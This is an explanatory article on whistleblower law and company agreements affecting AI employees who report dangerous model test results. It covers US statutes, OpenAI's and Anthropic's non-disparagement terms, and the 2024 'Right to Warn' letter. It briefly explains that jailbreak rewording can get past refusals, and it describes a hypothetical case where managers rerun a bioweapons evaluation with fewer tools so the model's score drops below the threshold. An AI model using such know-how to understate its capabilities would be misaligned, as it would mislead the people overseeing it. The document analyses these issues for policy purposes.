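# Whistleblower protections and rewards for AI employees who report undisclosed dangerous findings

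## What whistleblower law covered before 2024

The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) defines a whistleblower as an employee who reports misconduct or illegal activity by an employer. The laws it collects all forbid the employer to punish the employee for the report. Employees of companies that develop advanced AI models fit this definition poorly. They may learn that a model is dangerous months before anyone outside the company does, but the danger may not involve anything illegal. Before 2024, they had to rely on laws written for other people, such as civil servants, accountants and railway workers.

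### How developers test models for danger

Before a release, a developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers, try to find out what the model could help a malicious user do. For biological weapons, they may question the model about the steps an attacker would find hardest and compare its answers with those of experts. They may also give novices a task with and without the model's help and measure the difference. The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A model that refuses a blunt request may comply once someone rewords it (a "jailbreak"), and a model will often score higher with search tools and several attempts per question than with one attempt and no tools. A low score can therefore result from inadequate testing as well as from a lack of ability in the model.

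Some developers connect these results to a safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capability levels and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, and AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dates OpenAI's to 18 December of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original idea as "if-then" commitments, under which a company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level. Later versions changed the details, but the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows this pattern by committing the company not to deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. In biology, "High" means the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe harm. According to the system card (the safety document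 that accompanies a release) for *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product had reached that level.

Few people see the raw results. At OpenAI, they go to a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders, who can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership then makes the final decision, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, and the company chooses what to publish.

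When a model crosses a threshold, the company has to build and check safeguards before it can sell the model, and a competitor may release first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its spring 2025 version, allowed deployment of a model past the threshold only once the stricter safeguards were in place. A manager who would rather not wait can either finish the safeguards faster or find that the model never crossed the threshold.

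### The evaluator's case

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a privately owned AI company in California runs the biological-weapons tests on a new model, and it scores above the threshold in the company's own safety framework. The release is three weeks away. Her managers order a second run, with fewer attempts per question and no search tool, and the score drops below the threshold. The company publishes only the second score. She believes the first is accurate and wants to tell someone who could act on it. Nobody has been harmed, and she cannot name a law the company has broken.

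An undisclosed dangerous finding is a test result or incident showing that a model can cause serious harm, which people inside the company know about but have not reported to those outside who should know.

Legal writers have used similar hypothetical cases. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, describes a company that deploys a model after its own tests show that a jailbroken version gives extremely effective help with bioweapons. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a model that can plan devastating cyberattacks and a company that publicly misrepresents its safety tests.

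### The parts of a whistleblower law

Anyone drafting a whistleblower law has to settle six questions, and an employee who fails to meet the law's terms on even one of them can lose all protection.

- Who has protection. Employees nearly always do. Contractors, former staff and people at outside testing firms often do not.
- What they may report. Most laws cover violations of law. Some also cover a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a standard that protects warnings of a concrete, serious danger even where no law has been broken.
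- To whom. An internal channel is a route within the company, such as a manager, a hotline or the board. An external channel leads to a regulator, prosecutor, legislature or other outside body. Journalists rarely count.
- What the reporter must believe. Under a test of reasonable belief, she has protection if her concern was reasonable when she raised it, even if it proves wrong.
- Who must prove what. Employers seldom admit why they dismissed someone, so a case can turn on which side has to prove the reason.
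- The remedy, which may be money, the old job back, or both.

A report that satisfies the first four conditions is a protected disclosure. The law then forbids retaliation, which is punishment such as dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or a lawsuit. On the second point, the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, recommends leaving the subject matter open to all possible risks, on the grounds that a list of specified dangers restricts what people can report.

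### Federal law

Employment in the United States is at will by default, meaning that an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law provides otherwise. Whistleblower protections are exceptions to that rule. Congress has passed them industry by industry and has never passed a general one for the private sector. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists protections for workers in nuclear energy (1978), the federal government (1989), airlines (2000) and Wall Street (2010). By 2012, at least 18 federal statutes protected private-sector whistleblowers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*.

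Some of these statutes are generous. Bullock and Arnold point out that railway workers are protected when they report hazardous safety or security conditions. That protection does not cover an evaluator at an AI company. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to employers generally, but it concerns safety at work, which does not include the risk of a stranger obtaining a biological weapon.

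The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 has the wording that would best suit an AI employee who reports a dangerous finding. A federal agency may not punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Violations of law, gross mismanagement and abuse of authority are separate grounds, so she does not have to show that any law was broken. Her belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer, with the essential facts that she knew or could readily find out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Her motive is irrelevant. An agency also may not enforce a non-disclosure agreement (a contract that forbids revealing confidential information) unless it contains a set statement preserving whistleblower rights.

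But the Act covers federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, and it excludes the FBI, the CIA and several other intelligence agencies. It would cover the evaluator only if she tested models for a government agency. Even then, she would probably have to connect the danger to something the government had done or failed to do, because the objective test refers to "the actions of the Government".

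*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that private-sector protections generally apply to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, which leaves out AI-safety warnings. That is a fair summary, with an exception that could matter to AI companies. A public-contracts statute that Congress enacted in 2013 and made permanent in 2016 extends the danger standard to employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees. A parallel provision does the same for contractors of the Defense Department and NASA.

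If the evaluator's company had a contract with a civilian agency, she could take her first score to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Justice Department, the official who oversees the contract, or the person inside the company responsible for dealing with misconduct. The danger ground is not limited to matters involving the contract, the grant or federal money, as most of the section's other grounds are. It is less certain how a court would treat a report about a commercial model unconnected with the contract. The section does not protect employees of a company without federal contracts or grants.

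The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron collapsed, looks more promising at first because it deals with false statements. Its employee protection, reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, applies to companies with publicly traded securities and the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. According to The Employment Law Group's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act Whistleblower Retaliation Provision*, it also applies to private companies that work as their contractors, subcontractors or agents. The employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or fraud against shareholders. She may report to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator.

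Danger to the public is not on that list. The evaluator would not be covered at all if she worked for a privately owned company that does no work for a listed one. At a listed company's AI laboratory, she could argue that the lower score misled investors about a product on which the share price depended. That argument might succeed, but her complaint would then be mainly about the shareholders, not the bioweapon. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added cash rewards for tips to the SEC, but again only for securities violations.

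Where Sarbanes-Oxley does apply, the rules of proof favour the employee. She has to show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal, and the employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Congress took these rules from the airline statute of 2000.

### California and New York

LawAI regards section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important existing protection for employees at frontier AI companies, because most of those companies are headquartered in California. The section, as published in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. She may tell a government or law enforcement agency, a person with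 authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Two details help a tester in particular. The protection holds even if disclosing the information is part of her job, so the employer cannot argue that she was merely handing in her results. The employer also may not punish her on the suspicion that she is about to report.

The word "violation" limits this protection. If the evaluator writes to the company's head of safety and then to a state official, and the company dismisses her, her lawyer has to identify in court the law she thought the company was breaking. Her employer's safety framework is a company policy, and no California or federal statute in 2023 required a developer to follow its own threshold for biological weapons. The employee notice in *Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the California state university CSUDH, also lists unsafe working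 conditions, but only in relation to employees' safety and health.

Her best hope would be to recast the danger as a deception. The company gave its customers a flattering score while it held a worse one, and consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims about products. She would need only reasonable cause to believe that the company had deceived its customers, without having to prove it. Bullock and Arnold are doubtful about cases of this kind. They write that an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, because American criminal law contains some very broad offences. They consider the illegality "at the very least highly uncertain" before a disaster, and doubt that a dismissed employee would have any legal recourse.

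The evaluator's position is worse if she discloses trade secrets, which unpublished test methods and results may well be. Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee against action by her employer for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but LawAI explains that their sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. With no violation to report, the evaluator lacks protection both when she contests her dismissal and if the company sues her over the documents.

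New York's law was narrower still until January 2022. The old section 740 of the state's Labor Law (*Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition*, McKinney's Consolidated Laws of New York, 2021) protected a report only if the employer had violated a law and the violation created a substantial and specific danger. Health care fraud was a separate ground. Employees who reasonably but mistakenly believed their employer had broken the law were not protected. In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), the New York Appellate Division held that an employee had to prove an actual violation, and it upheld the dismissal of the claim.

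The legislature then rewrote the section. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who reasonably believes that a practice violates a law *or* poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The section now also covers former employees and individual contractors.

The evaluator would have much better prospects if she worked in a New York office. Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip that step if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The last exception seems to fit because her managers ordered the second run. She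 could then go to any federal, state or local agency, to the police or to a legislator.

She could still lose. The danger has to be specific, and here the harm would come from an unknown person who misuses the model at an unknown time. Commenting on similar words in a later federal bill, Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative future harms will probably not qualify. A score above a written threshold is far better evidence than a general fear, and the company chose the threshold. The company would answer that the second run showed no danger, and the two sides would then argue over whether her belief was reasonable. Employers commonly contest this point. In the New York case *Cueto v. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), the employer argued that the plaintiff could not establish a reasonable belief that it had broken a law. If the court decides that a claim had no basis in law or fact,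 it may order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees.

Most states protect only reports of legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. LawAI also cites Illinois, but Illinois's standard for reports of danger took effect only in 2025.

The statutes also differ in what an employee can do after she has lost her job.

| Law | Where she complains | Time limit | What she can recover |
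|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Secretary of Labor; federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, special damages including legal fees |
| Federal contractor section | Inspector general of the agency; federal court later | Three years | Reinstatement, damages including back pay, legal costs |
| California section 1102.5 | Court | None in the section itself | Legal fees; the employer also faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other penalties |
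| New York section 740 | Court, with a right to a jury | Two years | Reinstatement or front pay, lost wages and benefits, legal fees; possible civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for wilful, malicious or wanton violations |

An employee whom no statute covers may still have a claim under the common law, which judges make through their decisions. Courts typically forbid at least dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, and this rule often protects reports that improve public safety. LawAI objects that, in practice, the doctrine varies so much between states and depends so much on the facts that even a lawyer finds it hard to tell an employee whether she would be protected when she is deciding whether to report.

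### Danger without illegality

Most of these laws rest on the assumption that anything worth reporting is already illegal. That is roughly true in an old, heavily regulated industry, where a serious danger will usually involve breaking some rule. In 2023, few such rules applied to AI developers. Bullock and Arnold compare this to the file-sharing service Napster, which began in 1999, when it was unclear whether it was legal. By the time the courts had decided, other services with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not settle their legal status until 2005.

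Concealment raises the same problem. Withholding a test result is illegal only where a securities rule, a licence condition, a ban on misleading claims or some other law requires disclosure. The evaluator's company would probably have been within its rights to publish no score. Publishing only the lower one could mislead people, which gave her some legal basis for a report.

One federal duty might have helped. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results, and hiding a result from a mandatory report might have been the legal violation that was otherwise missing. The duty applied only above a very high threshold of computing power, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Several states have since passed their own laws for AI developers.

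There are good arguments for the older rule. Courts are used to deciding whether an employer broke a law, while two competent testers can disagree about which run of a test was fair. LawAI adds that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring away their staff. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. These are good reasons to restrict who may receive a report, but weaker reasons to leave an evaluator unprotected when she reports in confidence to the government. As a compromise, LawAI proposes protecting warnings of danger that go to a designated office equipped to handle secrets. In 2023 no statute had designated such an office for AI, so even an evaluator with legal protection would have had to work out which agency could interpret her score.

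## OpenAI's departure agreements, 2017 to July 2024

Contracts can stop employees from speaking even where no law does. Many technology companies require staff to sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticize the company even on the basis of public information. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

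*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post by people outside the company, dates OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements to 2017 or earlier. The threat to equity came later. OpenAI was still a non-profit in 2017, and a person who worked there that year replied to the post that there had been no equity to lose. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message obtained by Vox that the equity provision dated from 2019.

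### How the agreements worked

OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay as units, which resemble shares. A quarter of a grant normally vested (became the employee's own) after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Because the company was private, employees could not sell their units on a stock market. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which OpenAI let holders sell to approved buyers.

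Section 7.5(c) of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed the units, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If an employee did not sign, the company would cancel all her units. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, and the section did not mention criticism. Although it let OpenAI decide the form and substance of the release, with a few exceptions, a new employee who read it carefully could reasonably have expected to give up only some legal claims.

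She saw the full terms only when she left. The exit letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned repeated the 60-day condition. The General Release that went with it had these main terms:

- In return for signing, the employee kept her vested units. A contract normally needs "consideration", something of value that each side gives the other, and OpenAI was offering her only what she had already earned.
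- She could not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The term had no end date and no exception for true statements.
- She had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if one of them told anyone else.
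- She had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret, including its data, policies, practices and operational procedures. The confidentiality agreement she had signed on joining also stayed in force.
- She gave up existing legal claims against the company, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation, except where the law forbids such a waiver. She could still give information to a government investigation, but she waived any money that might come from it, a term that whistleblowers later challenged in a complaint to the SEC.
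- If she broke the agreement, OpenAI could claim damages and legal fees and take back the units.

Departing employees had seven days to sign the release, although the equity agreement allowed 60. Vox published emails in which OpenAI's representatives enforced the shorter deadline. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed, with only a week to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk what could be millions of dollars.

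One former employee refused the first set of documents and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him a new set, this time threatening to exclude him from future tender offers if he did not sign. Section 7.9 of the equity agreement allowed this by letting the manager of the units choose who could sell. He would still own his units but might never be able to turn them into cash, and OpenAI could still truthfully state that it had not cancelled them.

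The equity agreement also let OpenAI buy out a former employee at "fair market value" whenever it chose. It could reduce a leaver's units to zero at its sole discretion, but only after removing the person on one of several listed grounds. This power was narrower than Vox reported, since Vox described it as applying to anyone the company dismissed. However, one of the grounds was a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests, and OpenAI could plausibly make that finding about a prominent critic.

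Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A court might well have refused to enforce the release. Beth Barnes, who signed it and now leads the AI testing organisation METR, commented on the LessWrong post that, according to legal advice she received later, the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. But an employee with seven days to decide could not be sure of that, and challenging the agreement would have meant private arbitration against OpenAI, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

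### Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox reports

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. He wrote that he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI systems generally smarter than humans. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) reported that he confirmed he had to surrender what would probably have become a huge sum of money. She gives no figure for him, but estimates that the vested equity at risk for a departing employee was likely worth millions.

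Piper's article appeared in Vox on 17 May 2024, the week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks, resigned. It revealed the lifelong ban on criticism, the threat to vested equity and the rule against acknowledging the agreement. After publication, a spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources understood this to be a change of policy, but when she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality".

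If OpenAI's statement was accurate, Kokotajlo kept his units. He could not have known that when he refused to sign, because every document the company used indicated he would lose them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that the company had never used it, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have known.

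Vox's second report, on 22 May, compared that statement with company documents. Altman had signed the Aestas equity agreement in three places on 10 April 2023. The agreement cancels the units of anyone who fails to sign a release within 60 days. Kwon signed the exit letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. When Vox asked how the clauses could have entered the equity agreement without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

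Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman knew, but his signature is weaker evidence than that. It shows that he approved the agreement, but chief executives sign long contracts that their lawyers have drafted, and the release clause is on page 51. Kwon's position is more awkward because the exit letter is short and states the condition in one plain sentence. He wrote to staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

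Some former employees did not believe Altman. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, stated in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew about the threat. Markov is a critic testifying in a contested case, and the published documents cannot confirm his claim. They do show that the threat was a standard part of OpenAI's equity and exit paperwork.

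### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI reversed its policy on 22 and 23 May. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a memo to former employees seen by CNBC, the company promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and not to enforce non-solicitation terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a majority of past employees were covered.

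The exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee, seems to have affected few people. Piper, commenting on the LessWrong post, named Sutskever as one of them and thought the Anthropic leaders who had left OpenAI were probably covered too. Jacob Hilton, a former employee whom OpenAI had released from his non-disparagement obligation, guessed that the exception covered the people who originally left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

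In some release emails, OpenAI also wrote that it did "not intend to enforce the Agreement" at all. In others, it released the person only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, so they still had to keep the agreement secret. The person who had worked there in 2017 received one of these narrower emails, and realised that announcing the release would reveal the secret agreement. OpenAI gave permission when asked. Barnes was also unsure whether her own email was legally binding, because the original contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides.

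OpenAI kept its control over sales of units. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (June 2024), former staff could sell only if they complied with all applicable company policies "as determined by OpenAI". In at least two tender offers, former staff could sell up to $2 million of units, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. In late May, one former employee asked the company whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell, but had not received an answer by the time CNBC published its article.

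OpenAI told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of what they signed, and that it did not expect this to change. One reason it treated some groups differently was that everyone in the same tender offer must by law receive certain financial information, which OpenAI did not want to give to people who now worked for competitors. But OpenAI's statement about future sales was only a forecast. Vox had asked it to commit to not excluding anyone from selling because they had criticised the company or refused to sign, and OpenAI had not done so by the time of Vox's second report.

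### Tracking who was still bound

The secrecy term made it hard for outsiders to find out whom the agreements covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, published on 30 May, gave an incomplete list of former staff. It estimated that over 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. Its method was based on the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. Removing the notice suggests that the company has received such an order. Similarly, if former employees who were free to speak said so, the silence of the others would be more noticeable.

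The compilers worried most about people who had gone on to test AI models or advise governments, including senior staff at the British and American AI safety institutes. Someone reading an official's assessment of OpenAI could not know whether the official had promised never to criticise the company. Hilton thought this overstated the problem, because people in such jobs usually avoid criticising particular companies anyway. Other commenters replied that a public official should at least disclose such a promise, which the secrecy term had forbidden.

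The list was poor evidence of how many people remained bound. Several people on it had never signed, and others had practical reasons not to announce their release, such as wanting to stay out of a public controversy. Piper wrote that she was confident OpenAI had withdrawn the agreement widely. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the reversal later told her they had been released. Apart from the mutual cases, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. People who had signed earlier sometimes had to write to the company first. Her account deserves more weight than a count of public statements because she was in direct contact with those affected.

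### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements that the signer had to keep secret. Neel Nanda, a researcher who worked there for six months and left in mid-2022, confirmed that he had signed one as part of his separation agreement. He published the clauses, in which each side promised not to make disparaging or untrue remarks about the other and to keep the "terms and existence" of the agreement confidential.

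Nanda's terms were milder than OpenAI's. He received cash for signing, and the company did not threaten to take back anything he had already earned, although he had no equity to lose. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. The ban on criticism explicitly exempted protected disclosures under British employment law and reports of crimes or regulatory breaches. Even so, he wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing.

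Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied for the company in July 2024. He wrote that it had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. It had begun removing them on 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one could now say so, and that the company would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns.

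McCandlish also expressed regret that some past agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Nanda's agreement clearly barred him from mentioning it. When others objected, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic released Nanda from both clauses after he asked, but it did not announce a general release from the ban on criticism. McCandlish added that the company would continue to honour its own obligations under mutual agreements.

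### What each term would have stopped

If the evaluator had signed OpenAI's 2024 paperwork on leaving a company that used it, the two main restrictions would have applied to different statements.

| What she might say | Non-disparagement term | Confidentiality term |
|---|---|---|
| In a blog post, that the published score looks implausibly low for so capable a model | Forbidden | Allowed, if she relies only on public information |
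| To a biosecurity expert, how the first run worked, without criticism | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| To a journalist, that managers replaced a high score with a low one | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| To a federal agency that is investigating the company, the first score | Allowed | Allowed under the release |

The exception for government investigations would have been less useful than it looks, because she would still have had to find the right agency.

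She also still works at the company, three weeks before the launch. OpenAI presented its release only to departing employees, so the non-disparagement term would not yet have applied to her. But the confidentiality agreement would have bound her since her first day. It would have barred her from publishing the first score or giving it to a journalist, and OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 would not have changed that.

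Barnes's experience supports this view of the two terms. She ranked confidentiality agreements first among the things that discourage people from criticizing AI companies on safety, because they cover anything a person has observed inside. She ranked the companies' informal power second, such as their ability to withhold research collaboration or make life harder for a critic's colleagues, and researchers' own wish to remain neutral experts third. As far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties for disparagement had never affected her decisions, and she had assumed that the non-disparagement term did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. However, she had sold all her equity in 2023, so OpenAI had less leverage over her than over most departing employees.

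Kokotajlo's case suggests the same. He had refused the non-disparagement term, yet when he helped to organise an open letter in June 2024, his public allegations contained few details. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the newspaper article about the letter: some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that agreements the signatories had accepted as a condition of employment might have prevented them from saying more. Alternatively, Kokotajlo may have had no more serious incident to report.

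Barnes wanted AI companies to abolish non-disparagement terms and to protect employees who must disclose confidential information to report safety concerns. The evaluator would have needed that protection, because she could not show outsiders her evidence, the first score, without disclosing a confidential test result.

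## The right-to-warn letter and the complaint to the SEC, June to December 2024

OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 freed most former staff to criticise the company but left their confidentiality agreements in place. On 4 June, less than two weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking the companies for commitments that went further. That same month, OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices investment fraud, that OpenAI's agreements already broke federal law.

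### Who signed the letter

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Seven people signed by name. Five of them, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. The seventh, Neel Nanda, had moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind and was the only named signatory still working at one of the companies. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

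Nanda wrote that he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers, and that he signed partly to make clear the letter was not only about OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, found it telling that every current OpenAI signatory stayed anonymous, but noted that the group was a small percentage of the company's past and present staff. Their anonymity suggests they feared retaliation, but does not show that OpenAI would have retaliated.

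The signatories argued that AI companies know much about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share that knowledge with governments. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity. The evaluator faces both problems.

### What the four principles would have changed

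The letter contains four principles for companies to adopt voluntarily. Saunders explained each with examples in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* and stressed that they were "principles, not laws", with details still to settle.

Under the first promise, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" is broader than cancelling, and would plausibly cover barring a critic from the tender offers in which OpenAI staff sell their units. Saunders complained that OpenAI had still not ruled out such exclusions. With this promise, the evaluator could leave her job, keep her equity and write that the published score looked implausibly low, but she still could not reveal the first score.

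The second principle, which would have helped her most, calls for a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees can reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders wanted each report to go to all of them at once, so that no single recipient could suppress it. His example of a bad system is a phone line to one board member who can tell who is calling. The independent organisation would have to keep the company's secrets, but it could announce that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue.

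A dismissal at OpenAI shows why employees might want both anonymity and an outside recipient. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the company's long-term safety team, said in a podcast interview that he had received an official warning for giving the board a memo about weak protection against espionage. OpenAI later dismissed him, and its main stated reason was that he had leaked information. He said the company also told him that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. Mowshowitz cautioned that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

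Three weeks before the release, the evaluator could have used such a process to send the first score to people able to interpret it. She would not have had to work out which agency was responsible. But she might not have stayed anonymous, because few people would have known about both test runs.

The third principle asks companies to support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise risk-related concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders defined trade secrets narrowly, as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to replicate it. Confidential information is much broader and can include everything a company has not published. He thought an employee should be able to tell outsiders, for example, if people at the company openly told each other that they did not care whether its AI made fair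 decisions.

Under his definition, the evaluator could tell a journalist that her managers had replaced a high score with a low one, because neither number would help a competitor build the model. Her employer would probably prefer the broader legal meaning of a trade secret, which may well include unpublished test results. The letter does not define the term, so she could not be sure she was protected until the company adopted a definition.

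The fourth principle is that a company will not retaliate against employees who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should not release more than necessary, and that they should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company has one. Until such a process exists, the signatories held, employees should remain free to go to the public.

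If the evaluator's company had no such process, she could therefore have taken the first score straight to a newspaper. She might have been worse off at a company that had one. In Saunders's example of good practice, the company has 30 days to respond before the employee talks to a reporter, and the evaluator's model would be released after three weeks, before that period ended.

### Objections to the fourth principle

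Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, publicly told the signatories that they were making "a serious error". He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. But he thought disclosures of confidential information from leading AI companies could be "outright dangerous" even when the employee meant well, and the letter would let safety staff make them on their own judgement.

He also worried that the request would damage trust. AI companies had let their employees talk openly about catastrophic risks, he argued, on the understanding that they would not share confidential information. If safety staff reserved the right to share it, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. He would have accepted a narrower request to let employees discuss risk without revealing confidential material. That would not have helped the evaluator, because all her evidence is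 confidential.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, even though they knew she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is encouraging but only partly answers Achiam, because Askell was describing objections she raised inside the company. Her colleagues might have been less welcoming if they had expected her to take those objections to a newspaper.

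Hilton defended the letter by arguing that the public has no good way to tell whether a company keeps its voluntary safety commitments. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, he said, if managers gave the testing team too little time, the team might have nobody to complain to except the company. Saunders presented public disclosure as a fallback that employees should never need if the other processes are fair and responsive. The threat of disclosure would also give companies a reason to make those processes work.

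The signatories did not fully settle who decides that a process has failed. A 30-day limit works well when the company ignores a report, because anyone can check the date. But the evaluator's company might reply on day 29 that it had considered her concern and trusted the second run. Saunders wrote that companies should avoid retaliating against people who go public "claiming the process has failed", which in practice leaves the decision to the employee. Achiam's objection is strongest here. One remedy would be to let the independent organisation decide whether the company had dealt with the concern, but the letter does not give it that role.

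Mowshowitz supported the first three principles and thought the fourth went too far. He did not believe any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and he expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. But he distinguished between firing an employee, taking her equity and suing her, and considered it "highly reasonable" to ask that companies at least not sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm. He thought an employee should break the rules in an extreme case and accept the consequences. If companies agreed not to sue, she might still lose her job but would not have to defend a lawsuit as well.

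OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders, as reported in Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024). The company also warned that disclosures could harm America's lead in AI and help "bad actors" misuse its technology. It did not commit to the four principles. Google declined to comment. According to McCandlish, Anthropic had begun removing its standard non-disparagement terms three days before the letter appeared.

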